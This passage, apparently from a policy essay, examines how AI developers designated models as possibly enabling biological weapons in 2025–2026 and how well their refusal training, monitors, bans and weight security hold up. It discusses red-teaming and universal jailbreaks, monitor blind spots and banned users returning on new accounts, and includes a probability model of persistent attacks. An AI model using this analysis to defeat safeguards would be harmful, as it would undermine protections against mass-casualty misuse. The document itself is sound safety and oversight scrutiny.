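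Stein-Perlman could find this gap because Anthropic had said which attackers it meant to stop. OpenAI had disclosed less, so he could only guess that its security was a little above the second of five levels on a scale devised by RAND, a research organisation. If commentators reward companies only for having few visible weaknesses, they encourage the companies to publish less. Anthropic therefore deserves its higher rating for disclosure, even though its disclosures gave critics more to attack.

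The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, ranked AI companies on safety more broadly in its Summer 2025 AI Safety Index. According to Fortune (2025), it found that OpenAI and Anthropic had become more transparent, but that every major AI company still lacked a robust safety strategy.

### Google DeepMind and xAI in August 2025

On 1 August, two weeks after the launch of ChatGPT agent, Google DeepMind took a similar step with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that pursues several lines of reasoning at once. Its framework has a "critical capability level" for models that could significantly help someone with few resources to cause mass casualties, and a lower alert threshold that warns the company when a model is getting close. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had reached the alert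 threshold and that the critical level could not be ruled out without more study, so the company was "taking a precautionary approach".

The company explained its concern about the model fairly well. Fifteen experts, eight of them from Google, worked through attack scenarios and estimated how much the model would improve an attacker's chances. They thought it gave substantially more help than web search with some stages. Outside testers found some of its answers usable but also found mistakes that only an expert would notice.

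Google DeepMind disclosed much less about its protections. It listed the types of measure, such as blocking dangerous answers, reviewing usage and disabling accounts, but gave no figures for how well they worked. It based its conclusion that they addressed the risk on an unpublished internal safety case, which its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before launch. It did claim, in terms others could assess, that its security was in line with RAND's second level. Stein-Perlman found this claim entirely credible but the security too weak, because he thought models of that generation needed the third level to keep criminals from stealing and spreading the weights.

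xAI came last and said least that could be called precautionary. Its release of Grok 4 without safety information in July had drawn public objections from safety researchers at rival companies. As Transformer reported, OpenAI's Boaz Barak called the handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, though it had not published the results.

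xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, contains those results. The company called Grok 4's expert-level biology "the area of highest concern". The version on its website scored 71% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against about 22% for human experts. xAI used only the questions without images, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the scores of OpenAI's models.

xAI responded by adding filters against biological and chemical weapons requests to all its products. It described them as "narrow, topically-focused" and gave no results for the filters themselves. It did report that the model answered at most 1% of a broad set of harmful requests, even when the requests came with a jailbreak. But Stein-Perlman doubted its claims, because the model still answered direct questions about making a nerve agent. He allowed that xAI might have intended narrow filters.

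Unlike the other three companies, xAI didn't place its model at or near any threshold. It concluded that Grok 4 posed a low overall risk and argued that a high score on these tests shows capability and "not necessarily increased risk". The distinction is reasonable, but a company can use it to dismiss any high score.

The model card contains no claim about theft of the weights, but xAI claimed elsewhere that its security could stop a motivated thief without state backing. Stein-Perlman thought this very implausible, and noted that the press reported the same day that xAI had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with Grok.

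xAI did keep up the practice. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, it still listed filters against biological and chemical weapons requests. That December, in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), it acknowledged that advanced models without safeguards could lower the barrier to making such weapons. In 2026 it claimed that Grok 4.6 was the only system to score above 50% on both halves of a test that measures refusal of disguised hazardous requests and completion of routine biology. xAI has an obvious interest in that result, but it was at least competing on safeguards a year after releasing Grok 4 without a word about them.

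### Influence or coincidence

Four companies made these statements between May and August 2025. Stein-Perlman pointed out that the change was abrupt, since until that May AI companies had said their models lacked dangerous capabilities. This looks like a norm spreading, but the sequence would be much the same if the companies had developed similar models at about the same time.

There is a strong case that the timing was coincidental. OpenAI had been describing its models as on the cusp of the "High" threshold since February, before Anthropic acted, and Anthropic had anticipated its own decision when it released Sonnet 3.7. Google had published its framework in 2024, and the plan it followed for Deep Think came from a paper its researchers released in April 2025. The companies also drew on the same advice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, organised a meeting of biosecurity experts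 that informed Anthropic's view of the threat, and SecureBio's tests or staff contributed to the assessments at all four companies.

Rising capability can't be the whole explanation. According to Stein-Perlman, the companies had not shown that the previous generation of models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-pro, lacked dangerous biological capabilities. The small gain from o3 to ChatGPT agent also doesn't explain why OpenAI changed course between April and July. Better safeguards are the most likely reason, and Anthropic's example may be another. A company that admits its model may be dangerous risks alarming customers and regulators, but the risk is smaller when a competitor has already made the same admission and kept selling its product. No public evidence shows that Anthropic's example affected OpenAI's decision.

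Pressure from competitors is easier to see in the case of xAI, which published its results about five weeks after the public criticism. But the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models may also explain the publication. They began to apply on 2 August, and xAI noted that its card covered versions on sale in the EU.

### The developers outside the norm

Stein-Perlman's August 2025 list named only four developers. It left out Meta, which was then still releasing powerful models with open weights, and Chinese developers of open-weight models such as Moonshot AI, which had released Kimi K2 in July. He wrote that companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were doing "basically nothing on safety". The list may have been out of date by late 2026, because developers publish new safety information with each release.

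Makers of open-weight models have a structural reason not to make precautionary designations. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to remove its refusals, and the developer can't monitor how it is used. Anthropic acknowledged in its ASL-3 standard that, for this reason, it might be difficult or impossible for a model with public weights to pass the required tests. A developer that declared its open model possibly dangerous under such rules would come close to admitting that it shouldn't release the model. Precautionary designations are therefore easiest for companies that keep control of their models and can sell a designated product with safeguards.

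The holdouts matter because the companies that had adopted safeguards had reserved the right to relax them if others did not follow. OpenAI's framework lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to show that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic's policy at the time had a comparable clause, and the company promised to press the US government for regulation if it lowered its safeguards. Stein-Perlman found no such clause at xAI.

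### What became of the precedent at Anthropic

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The old version committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that the new version dropped the pledge to pause, so Anthropic would no longer stop development for lack of adequate safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and on risk reports.

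The rewrite of Anthropic's policy did not undo the May 2025 decision, because Anthropic believed its protections for Opus 4 were adequate and the pledge to pause never came into play. The rewrite matters if a model becomes dangerous before its safeguards are ready. The old policy required Anthropic to stop in that situation, which gave the company a strong reason to build protections early and gave the precautionary approach some of its force.

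Anthropic continued to report on biology under the new policy, and its claims became firmer. In 2025 it had said only that it couldn't rule out significant help to people with a basic technical education. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, published in June 2026, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help "well-resourced threat actors". It judged that the model had not crossed a higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. The 2025 and 2026 statements concern different attackers, so they don't show how the same risk changed over the year.

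## The objection that outsiders cannot check the decision

When OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High, it asked the public to trust its judgment, and critics objected that nobody outside the company could tell whether that judgment was right. Their main complaint was about how the company reached its conclusion from the test results. OpenAI published many results with each product but never stated which scores would put a model above the High threshold and which would put it below.

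OpenAI did not say what results would have persuaded it to leave ChatGPT agent undesignated in July 2025, or to designate o3 that April, so outsiders cannot check either decision. Acting as a precaution does not rule out naming such results. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics before the laboratory reports back is also acting on a suspicion, but she can name the result that would make her stop.

Some of the missing numbers probably exist as OpenAI's "indicative" scores. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) argued in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that sharing these scores more publicly would make the company's reports more transparent.

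Other companies have the same problem. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that AI developers often rely on internal tests, so third parties struggle to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. They also worry that if one company adopts a trigger that is weaker or harder to verify, its rivals will feel pressure to match it, and all of them can still claim to meet similar commitments.

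### The charge about o3

About five weeks before ChatGPT agent launched, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) set out the objection in detail. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all publishing test results as evidence that their models weren't too dangerous. The results often looked strong, but the companies usually didn't explain why strong results indicated safety or what would have changed their minds.

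One of Stein-Perlman's clearest cases is o3, which OpenAI placed below High despite its results on the four biology tests the company reported. OpenAI described the first test as reaching saturation, the point at which models score so high that a test no longer separates them. On the other three, by Stein-Perlman's account, o3 matched or substantially beat the human experts. He thought these results seemed to suggest that o3 had dangerous capabilities, and certainly didn't rule them out.

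OpenAI's remark that the experts whom o3 could help already knew the field doesn't answer him, because High concerns novices.

His reading depends on which experts one uses for comparison. On the tacit knowledge test, for instance, o3 beat a strong individual scientist but not the experts' consensus. OpenAI's verdict on o3 would make more sense if it regarded only beating the consensus as a danger sign, but it did not include even a sentence saying so.

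Reed and colleagues found another weakness in the April results. OpenAI used a version of SecureBio's virology test in which the model picks the single correct answer, and o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%. On the harder version that SecureBio recommends, in which the model must pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version therefore missed a gain in the skill that most worried biosecurity specialists. SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI had released its report, so OpenAI wasn't ignoring it.

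The other two companies' evidence had different gaps. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without any human scores for comparison. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold and repeatedly noted that it was less capable than Claude Opus 4. Stein-Perlman replied that a model weaker than a possibly dangerous one can still be dangerous.

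He also argued that companies underestimate their models by testing them badly. Meta's results on one set of cybersecurity tests rose from 5% to 100% when other researchers repeated them with better methods. Google DeepMind raised its model's score on a test of AI research from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by allowing several attempts. He called these examples cherry-picked, and none comes from biology. If biology tests have the same flaw, they would tend to make models look safer than they are, which weakens the case for OpenAI's "no" in April and strengthens the case for its "yes" in July.

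Stein-Perlman, unsure how much this mattered, wrote beneath the essay that he didn't expect test results to affect companies' safeguards or release decisions much in practice. OpenAI's next move was consistent with that expectation, since in July it changed its safeguards a great deal although most of the test scores barely changed.

### Too late, or without grounds

A reader who accepts the charge about o3 will think OpenAI's designation came too late, because the company was already selling a model with expert-level scores in April and waited three months to apply the safeguards for High. A sceptic can use the same results to argue that the designation was groundless, because GPT-5 did about as well as o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High.

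The two critics disagree about how dangerous the models are, but both needed to know why OpenAI cleared o3. If OpenAI had published its reasons, the first critic could have disputed them, and the second could have asked what had changed by August.

Noosphere89, a commenter on Stein-Perlman's essay, defended the companies' high bar, arguing that current tests are a poor guide to how useful a model is in real work. But the commenter couldn't understand why Anthropic had judged one of its new models possibly dangerous and the other not, and called the company's lack of openness about its reasoning a problem.

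### Epoch AI's review of eight developers

Four days after Stein-Perlman's essay, the research institute Epoch AI published a broader study of eight developers, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025). Ho and Berg found no public information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for biological risk. Meta had mentioned tests for Llama 4 but given almost no detail.

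Among the remaining three, the commonest type of test was the benchmark, a set of questions with fixed answers that a computer can grade.

| Developer and model | Biological risk tests reported | Share that were benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 10 | about 40% |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | 4 | about 50% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | about 80% |

These percentages are based on very few tests, and OpenAI's "half" is two tests. Benchmarks are the only tests that allow easy comparison between companies, but models had saturated two of the three benchmarks that companies used most. The exception was SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, where the best score at the time was o3's 43.8%.

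Ho and Berg's main point about benchmarks is that low scores are better evidence of safety than high scores are of danger. A model that fails the tests probably adds little danger, but one that does well might be dangerous or might just be good at exam questions. Once models pass nearly all the tests, the scores can no longer show whether a model is safe or dangerous.

The other tests were harder to interpret because the companies did not publish their scoring rules. For its trial of written weapons plans, Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at a fivefold improvement. People using only the internet scored 25%, so the threshold, taken literally, was 125%. That makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic had not published the scale. Stein-Perlman called the threshold absurd. Still, Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which gave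 no clear threshold for any individual test.

Ho and Berg concluded that the tests didn't provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still judged that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating its ASL-3 protections, because the tests made the danger plausible and didn't rule it out.

The review came out a month before OpenAI's first designation, but its reasoning supports that decision too. It gives much less support to OpenAI's verdict on o3. The model held the top score on the benchmark that Ho and Berg found most informative, and OpenAI had published fewer tests than Anthropic and a shorter biology section than it had for o1 and o3-mini.

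### Two replies

OpenAI's defenders can reply that some details are dangerous to publish. A full set of questions, with model answers, could teach the material it is meant to test. Even a list of the tasks where a model helps most could draw malicious people's attention to those tasks. Ho and Berg accept that this probably explains part of the secrecy, but they doubt that it explains all of it, because companies also omit harmless facts, such as the range of possible scores, whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, and who did the adversarial testing.

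The table lists the omitted details. The right-hand column gives the remedies proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests.

| Detail | Could publishing it help an attacker? | Remedy under STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Score that would rule a capability in or out | Hardly, since it is a number | Publish it, and say whether the developer set it before testing |
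| Results that would have changed the conclusion | Hardly, if stated in general terms | Publish them, and say whether the developer registered them in advance |
| Number of questions, format and method of scoring | Hardly | Publish them |
| An example question | Sometimes | Publish one with the sensitive parts removed |
| Methods used to draw out the model's best performance | Sometimes | Describe them, and show any sensitive part to an independent body that vouches for it |

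In a 2024 study, OpenAI published biology questions with the sensitive parts removed, so it could publish example questions the same way. Some omissions have other reasons. Prompting methods can be commercially valuable, and a published question can leak into the training data of later models and spoil the test. But none of these reasons applies to the first two rows, which list what an outsider needs in order to check OpenAI's decision.

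The other reply is that precaution exists for cases that evidence can't settle, so it makes no sense to demand a decisive test. This is a good argument against waiting for proof, but a company should still give its reasons, because acting on a suspicion requires some idea of what makes it strong enough. OpenAI described both o3 and GPT-5 as "on the cusp" but designated only GPT-5 as High. Without a stated trigger, a company can invoke precaution only when it is convenient.

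OpenAI is right to resist a fixed numerical trigger. A rule that triggered the safeguards when a model reached the median expert's score on the protocol questions would have designated o3 as High in April and reversed the decision in July, when OpenAI corrected the model's score. OpenAI could still publish a provisional rule and explain any departure from it.

### A decision that outsiders could check

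The STREAM reporting standard, released in August 2025, shows how to reconcile a company's judgment with outside scrutiny. Its creators, McCaslin and colleagues, include staff of SecureBio, the testing organisation METR and the research institute GovAI, and they consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, and a developer can meet each one fully, partly or not at all. Under the two that matter most here, a report should give the scores that would suggest a dangerous capability is present or absent, and state what evidence would have overturned its conclusion.

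They illustrate this with an imaginary developer that agrees to raise its model's risk level if at least three of five things happen:

- the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks;
- it improves novices' results by at least 30 percentage points;
- adversarial testers get past the safeguards at least 40% of the time;
- the company's own tests show a "major" increase in threat in four or more scenarios;
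- more than half of an expert panel wants stronger protections.

The imaginary developer sends this list to UK AISI and US CAISI before it begins testing. The rule leaves plenty of room for judgment about the panel and the scenarios, but an outsider could apply it. On SecureBio's tests, o3 beat the average expert on three benchmarks, so it would have met the first condition, and the argument about whether to designate it would have been about the other four.

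Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM reporting standard to the spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed then available. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for its test of protocol questions, but only 8 of 22 for its test of long written answers. Anthropic met 11 of 23 on its best-reported test, and Google DeepMind met 5 of 19 on its best. None of the three companies said what would have overturned its conclusion. The comparison is a little unfair, because the companies wrote these reports before the standard existed. Reed and colleagues also acknowledge that reasonable people could score the reports differently.

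STREAM is also narrow in scope, covering benchmarks but not trials with human participants. It measures how well a company reports its tests, so a company could satisfy it while publishing bad tests and a mistaken conclusion, though the reporting would let other people notice.

OpenAI would go further if it published a threshold in terms of risk, such as a number of expected casualties, but Anterola and colleagues tried to derive one in 2026 and concluded that the evidence was too thin. They calculate risk by multiplying the number of attempts a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm if it does. The chance of success is itself the product of the attacker's chances of getting through each of several stages in turn.

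Suppose, for illustration, that a model triples an attacker's chance of getting through the planning stage, from 20% to 60%. If the later stages together succeed once in 100 attempts, the overall chance rises from 0.2% to 0.6%. If they succeed once in 100,000, it rises from 0.0002% to 0.0006%. The model triples the overall chance in both cases, but the resulting risk differs a thousandfold. Most existing tests measure the early stages, where information matters most, and there are no agreed AI tests for the later stages with the gravest consequences. No one can therefore tell from a high score which case is closer to the truth.

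This partly excuses OpenAI for not publishing a number for the danger itself, but not for its silence about test scores. The company has been more explicit in cybersecurity. Anterola and colleagues report that in April 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in that area and published results against criteria it had set beforehand. In one test, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in 2 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for all developers, under which a single complete run within a fixed computing budget would trigger stronger safeguards. Anyone with access to the model and the simulation could check whether that had happened.

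### Progress since 2025

In biology, the biggest improvement has come from outside testers publishing their own findings. In 2025, OpenAI reported SecureBio's results in its system cards. In 2026, SecureBio released separate reports on two models it had tested before launch.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Access from 2 to 9 April 2026 | Limited release on 26 June 2026 |
| Safeguards during testing | OpenAI's biology filters off, refusal training still on | Filters off, plus a version without refusal training |
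| Virology Capabilities Test | 52% | about 54% |
| World-Class Biology | 53% | 68% |
| Comparison with human experts | Above every expert on all four knowledge tests | Above every expert on all four knowledge tests |

SecureBio's access improved between the two reports. With GPT-5.5, refusals prevented SecureBio from drawing firm conclusions about some practical tasks, and the testers didn't systematically examine how well the safeguards would withstand jailbreaks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the helpful-only version removed the problem of refusals.

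SecureBio has also published its working terms. Developers see a report before publication and may ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. Some developers pay for the testing, but payment never depends on the result. SecureBio keeps some questions private to tell whether a model has learned the others during training.

Independent reports still need careful reading because their scores for the same model can differ. In April, SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 scored 53% on World-Class Biology. Its June summary put GPT-5.6 Sol about nine points ahead of GPT-5.5, which implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5. The most likely explanation is that SecureBio tested a different version of GPT-5.5 or set up the test differently.

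OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends that reports state the claim being tested, the exact system, the budget, the methods used to draw out the system's abilities and the checks for misleading results. It cites METR's tests of GPT-5.4, where excluding successes obtained through shortcuts cut the model's estimated time horizon, a measure of how long a task it can complete, from about 13 hours to about 6. The recommendations are sound, but they don't include stating which results would move a model across a threshold.

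SecureBio doesn't fill that gap either. It judged that GPT-5.5's tendency to steer conversations away from practical details probably limited its help to novices, but that the model might still help experienced people. SecureBio was judging a model that still refused, whereas the High designation depends on what the model could do without its safeguards. SecureBio has made OpenAI's evidence easier to check, but OpenAI still makes the decision alone.

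Anthropic's decisions have become harder to check in one respect. According to Anterola and colleagues, its policy no longer specifies in advance which tests would show that a model has crossed a biological threshold. It instead requires "a compelling argument" that the model doesn't significantly raise the risk. In its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, the company wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed even the lower threshold. The admission is candid, but outsiders have less to test than they did under the imperfect thresholds of 2025.

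Organisations that rate companies have found the same weakness across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. It used 65 criteria, many of them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would reach 54% overall. On analysing and evaluating risk, the part that covers thresholds, it would reach only 39%, so OpenAI does not yet have a good example in the industry to copy.

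Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments, so their percentages don't show whether a company made the right call about a particular model. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more of what companies do, with 33 indicators in six areas. Its summer 2025 edition found greater transparency at OpenAI and Anthropic, but a company can become more transparent in general without making it possible for outsiders to check a particular decision.

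Vague thresholds may soon matter in law too. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and a company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. To show that OpenAI had released a High model without the required safeguards, a regulator would first have to show that the model was High, which the framework leaves to OpenAI's "holistic judgment".

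For OpenAI's newest models, the question is whether they reach Critical, the threshold above High. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology and, according to Anterola and colleagues, presented its biology tests as a way of ruling out Critical. It hasn't published tests that define Critical either. Reaching Critical would oblige OpenAI to halt development, so an unexplained decision that a model falls below it would matter far more than the unexplained decision that o3 fell below High.

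## The objection that the safeguards were never shown to be enough

Until July 2025, OpenAI could defend a release by arguing that its model wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. It gave up that defence when it treated ChatGPT agent as High. If the model might help a novice make a biological weapon, the product's safety depends on its safeguards.

A developer can show that an AI system lacks dangerous capabilities, or that it is safe even if it has them. Stein-Perlman drew this distinction in August 2025 and called safeguards "load-bearing" in the second kind of argument, because the argument depends on them. When o3 failed to refuse a request, OpenAI could say that the answer wouldn't have helped a novice much, but it could no longer say that about ChatGPT agent.

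Showing that safeguards are enough is harder than showing that a model lacks a dangerous skill. A model that lacks a skill will usually still lack it after repeated requests, but a safeguard has to hold against people who learn from each refusal and try again. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but sets no numerical threshold, and critics complain that the company declared this standard met without showing that it was.

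### The protections OpenAI described

OpenAI first worked with outside specialists in biosecurity and virology to identify how an attacker might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus, and at which steps an AI model could make the difference. It settled on two routes to harm, one in which the model helps a novice, as in the definition of High, and one in which it directly helps an expert. The second goes beyond that definition, but the specialists were worried about it, and OpenAI says it guarded against this route before the launch.

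OpenAI then claimed that with the safeguards in place, "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model". It also said that it would detect and respond to any harmful help that got through before it led to severe harm, and that its security would reduce the risk of someone stealing the helpful-only version of the model. Several layers of protection support these claims.

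| Layer | What it does | What OpenAI reported about how well it works |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model declines weapons requests and discusses sensitive biology only in general terms | Safe answers to 87.9% and 96.9% of prompts in two difficult test sets |
| Two-stage monitor | A fast filter picks out conversations about biology, and a second model decides whether to block them | The filter caught 96.0% of biology content; the second model caught 83.8% of unsafe content in a difficult test set |
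| Enforcement | Software and human reviewers look for misuse and ban accounts, with referral to the police in extreme cases | A two-day trial in which staff banned every active tester |
| Fast fixes | A team looks for newly found jailbreaks, pays researchers who report them, and patches the product | No figures |
| Security of the weights | Limits on access, limits on outgoing data, and monitoring | No figures |

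The monitor checks everything the user writes, everything the agent sends to and receives from its tools, and the final answer.

### What the percentages measure

OpenAI tested the refusal training on two sets of prompts, counting an answer as safe if it was a refusal or a general reply that nobody could act on. The first set resembled real ChatGPT traffic, filtered to contain mostly borderline and high-risk requests, and the agent answered 96.9% of it safely. The second, harder set came from testers with PhDs relevant to biosafety, who had been trying to extract what the model was supposed to withhold. The agent answered 87.9% of those prompts safely.

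On the same two sets, o4-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI had not treated as High, scored 77.9% and 90.5%. The agent's training failed about half as often as o4-mini's on the harder set and about a third as often on the other.

The monitor's 84% figure comes from a different test. OpenAI collected examples that the monitor was likely to get wrong, including jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version, and biology experts labelled each one. Ordinary misuse is probably easier to spot, so the monitor may do better than 84% against most people. It may do worse against someone who studies its weaknesses, because that person can adapt their attacks and the test's examples were fixed.

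To catch most of the dangerous content, the monitor also had to block a lot that was acceptable. In the difficult test set, about 35% of what it flagged was not dangerous. OpenAI chose this balance deliberately and warned that the product would sometimes block safe uses. But false alarms also make bans harder to use, because a company can hardly close every account at the first flag if many flags are mistaken, and human reviewers need time to sort them out.

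OpenAI's human testing is hard to interpret. Sixteen testers, all with relevant PhDs, made 179 submissions from an early version of ChatGPT agent. They considered 110 unsafe and flagged the rest for a second look, including 25 cases where the product had refused too much. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI says it either fixed the problem before launch or decided, on review, that the content was allowed. It doesn't say how many cases fell into each group, so the testers might have found sixteen real failures or only a couple.

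FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, spent 40 hours over two weeks attacking ChatGPT agent. It found three weaknesses that let attacks past some layers of the safeguards but not all, and it thought the agent resisted biological jailbreaks better than other models it had tested in a comparable way. It also warned that the defences relied so heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use that this monitoring could be a "single point of failure".

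### Persistent users and replacement accounts

In July 2025, Stein-Perlman judged from these results that the training and the monitor were moderately robust, though he thought sophisticated users might well do better than the test prompts had. He was most skeptical of the assumption that users could not persistently jailbreak the system. He also doubted that bans would be effective, because he expected banned users to switch to other accounts. Finally, he noted that OpenAI had fixed the vulnerabilities outsiders found, so the results did not show how hard it would be to find another.

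OpenAI listed repeat offenders and people with several accounts among the vulnerabilities it had to address. It said its enforcement included measures against them but gave no evidence of how well those measures work. In a two-day trial, it sent the testers' conversations through the enforcement process, which queued every active tester for human review, and staff then banned them all. The trial shows that OpenAI can catch people who attack the product all day, but not that it can catch a careful user who comes back under another name.

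GPT-5 made it harder to show that the safeguards were enough, because OpenAI gave developers direct access to its thinking models. When someone uses a model through another company's product, OpenAI deals with the developer's account and may not see that person.

Stein-Perlman still ranked OpenAI ahead of most developers and did not argue that it should have held the agent back. He thought misuse through a company's own product was a fairly small part of the danger from AI, because companies largely know how to prevent it and could stop offering a model widely if the misuse became catastrophic. To him, current safeguards mattered mainly as a sign of whether companies are honest, open and on course to handle more powerful models. By that measure, a company that says its safeguards are sufficient should be able to prove it.

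### Fifty attempts: an illustration

Persistence matters because small failure rates add up. The following calculation is only illustrative, because it treats OpenAI's failure rates as if they applied to the same requests, although they come from different tests.

Suppose that the refusal training misses 12% of dangerous requests and the monitor misses 16%. If the two fail independently, a request gets past both with a probability of 0.12 × 0.16 = 0.0192, or about 1.9%. That sounds reassuring. But a user who makes 50 attempts, each with the same chance, succeeds at least once with a probability of

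1 − (1 − 0.0192)^50 ≈ 62%.

Changing the assumptions moves the result almost anywhere.

| Assumptions | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Independent layers, 50 independent attempts | 1.9% | 62% |
| The same, but the monitor's first filter also misses 4% | 2.3% | about 70% |
| The layers fail on the same requests, 50 attempts | 12% | over 99% |
| Independent layers, but a user who fails once always fails | 1.9% | 1.9% |
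| Independent layers and attempts, 10% chance of a ban after each failure, one account | 1.9% | 16% |
| The same, with five accounts used in turn | 1.9% | 59% |

Bans greatly reduce the chance of success if the user cannot return with a new account. If each failed attempt carries a 10% chance of a ban, the user has a probability of 0.0192 ÷ (0.0192 + 0.9808 × 0.10), or about 16%, of succeeding before being banned. But if the user can open five accounts in turn, the probability rises to 59%, nearly what it was without any bans. Recognising a person who has already been banned is therefore as important as banning them quickly, and OpenAI has published figures for neither.

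The assumption of independence is also doubtful. OpenAI uses the same list of dangerous kinds of biological content to train the model, run the monitor and pick out suspicious accounts, so if the list omits something, all three layers may miss it. The monitor's two stages aren't independent either, since the second never checks a conversation that the first has classified as unrelated to biology. In the worst case, every request that gets past the model's training also gets past the monitor, and each attempt has a 12% chance of getting through.

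One person's attempts are also correlated, which works in OpenAI's favour. Fifty versions of the same clumsy request are closer to one independent attempt than to fifty. In the extreme case, a user who fails once will always fail, and the chance of success stays at 1.9% however many times they try.

A single success is also far from enough to build a weapon, since OpenAI expects an attacker to need help over weeks or months. If the attacker needs 20 dangerous answers, getting them at 1.9% per attempt would take about 1,000 attempts on average. With the same 10% chance of a ban after each failure, the attacker would lose about 100 accounts. Few people would get that far, so on these assumptions the imperfect layers would protect quite well.

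An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on every kind of request, has to overcome the low odds of success only once. The most useful figures would therefore be how much work it takes to find one, how likely OpenAI is to catch the person during the search, and how long the method keeps working once found. The percentages for training and monitoring don't measure any of these.

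### What a safety case would need

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent contains a short version of a safety case. OpenAI concedes that someone might find a new universal jailbreak after launch, but considers the risk small enough because such jailbreaks are hard to find, people who look for them may get banned, and it expects to discover and fix the ones that become public.

These reasons are sensible, but OpenAI supports none of them with a measurement. It could have reported how many hours its testers needed to find each universal jailbreak, what share the monitors flagged before they succeeded, and how long each fix took. The last reason is also incomplete, because someone planning an attack has a strong incentive to keep a jailbreak private.

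OpenAI also considered the risk that dangerous help might leak out gradually, through many individually harmless answers. It called this risk low because the agent had given novices no significant advantage in the company's quiz on abrin and anthrax. But the quiz lasted an hour, far less than the time OpenAI thinks an attacker would need, and OpenAI's most detailed scenario concerned a respiratory virus. The quiz is therefore weak evidence about gradual leakage.

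OpenAI doesn't mention theft of the weights among the remaining risks in this part of the card, although its whole argument depends on the weights not being stolen. Stein-Perlman also raised the possibility that a sophisticated thief could sell the weights, publish them or store them carelessly, letting them reach extremists who could never have stolen them themselves. He said the companies avoid discussing this. OpenAI's single paragraph on security gives outsiders no way to assess either danger.

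OpenAI can answer that its internal Safeguards Report, which the Safety Advisory Group read, contains details that might help an attacker. That is a fair reason to withhold the design of the monitor or the jailbreaks, but a weaker reason to withhold how long the testers took to break the product, especially after OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses they used.

Some critics ask for more than anyone could deliver. Nobody knows how many people will try to misuse a model or how skilled they will be, so no developer can calculate the chance of a catastrophe precisely. But a developer can build a safety case from ranges and pessimistic assumptions, and can identify which assumption matters most. Judging by the figures in the table above, that would be the assumption that OpenAI can keep banned users out.

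### The reply from government testing

OpenAI's best evidence on persistence comes from government testers. UK AISI found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI fixed them. US CAISI, which also had early access to test the biological safeguards, later found two security flaws in the agent that were unrelated to biology, and OpenAI fixed those within one business day.

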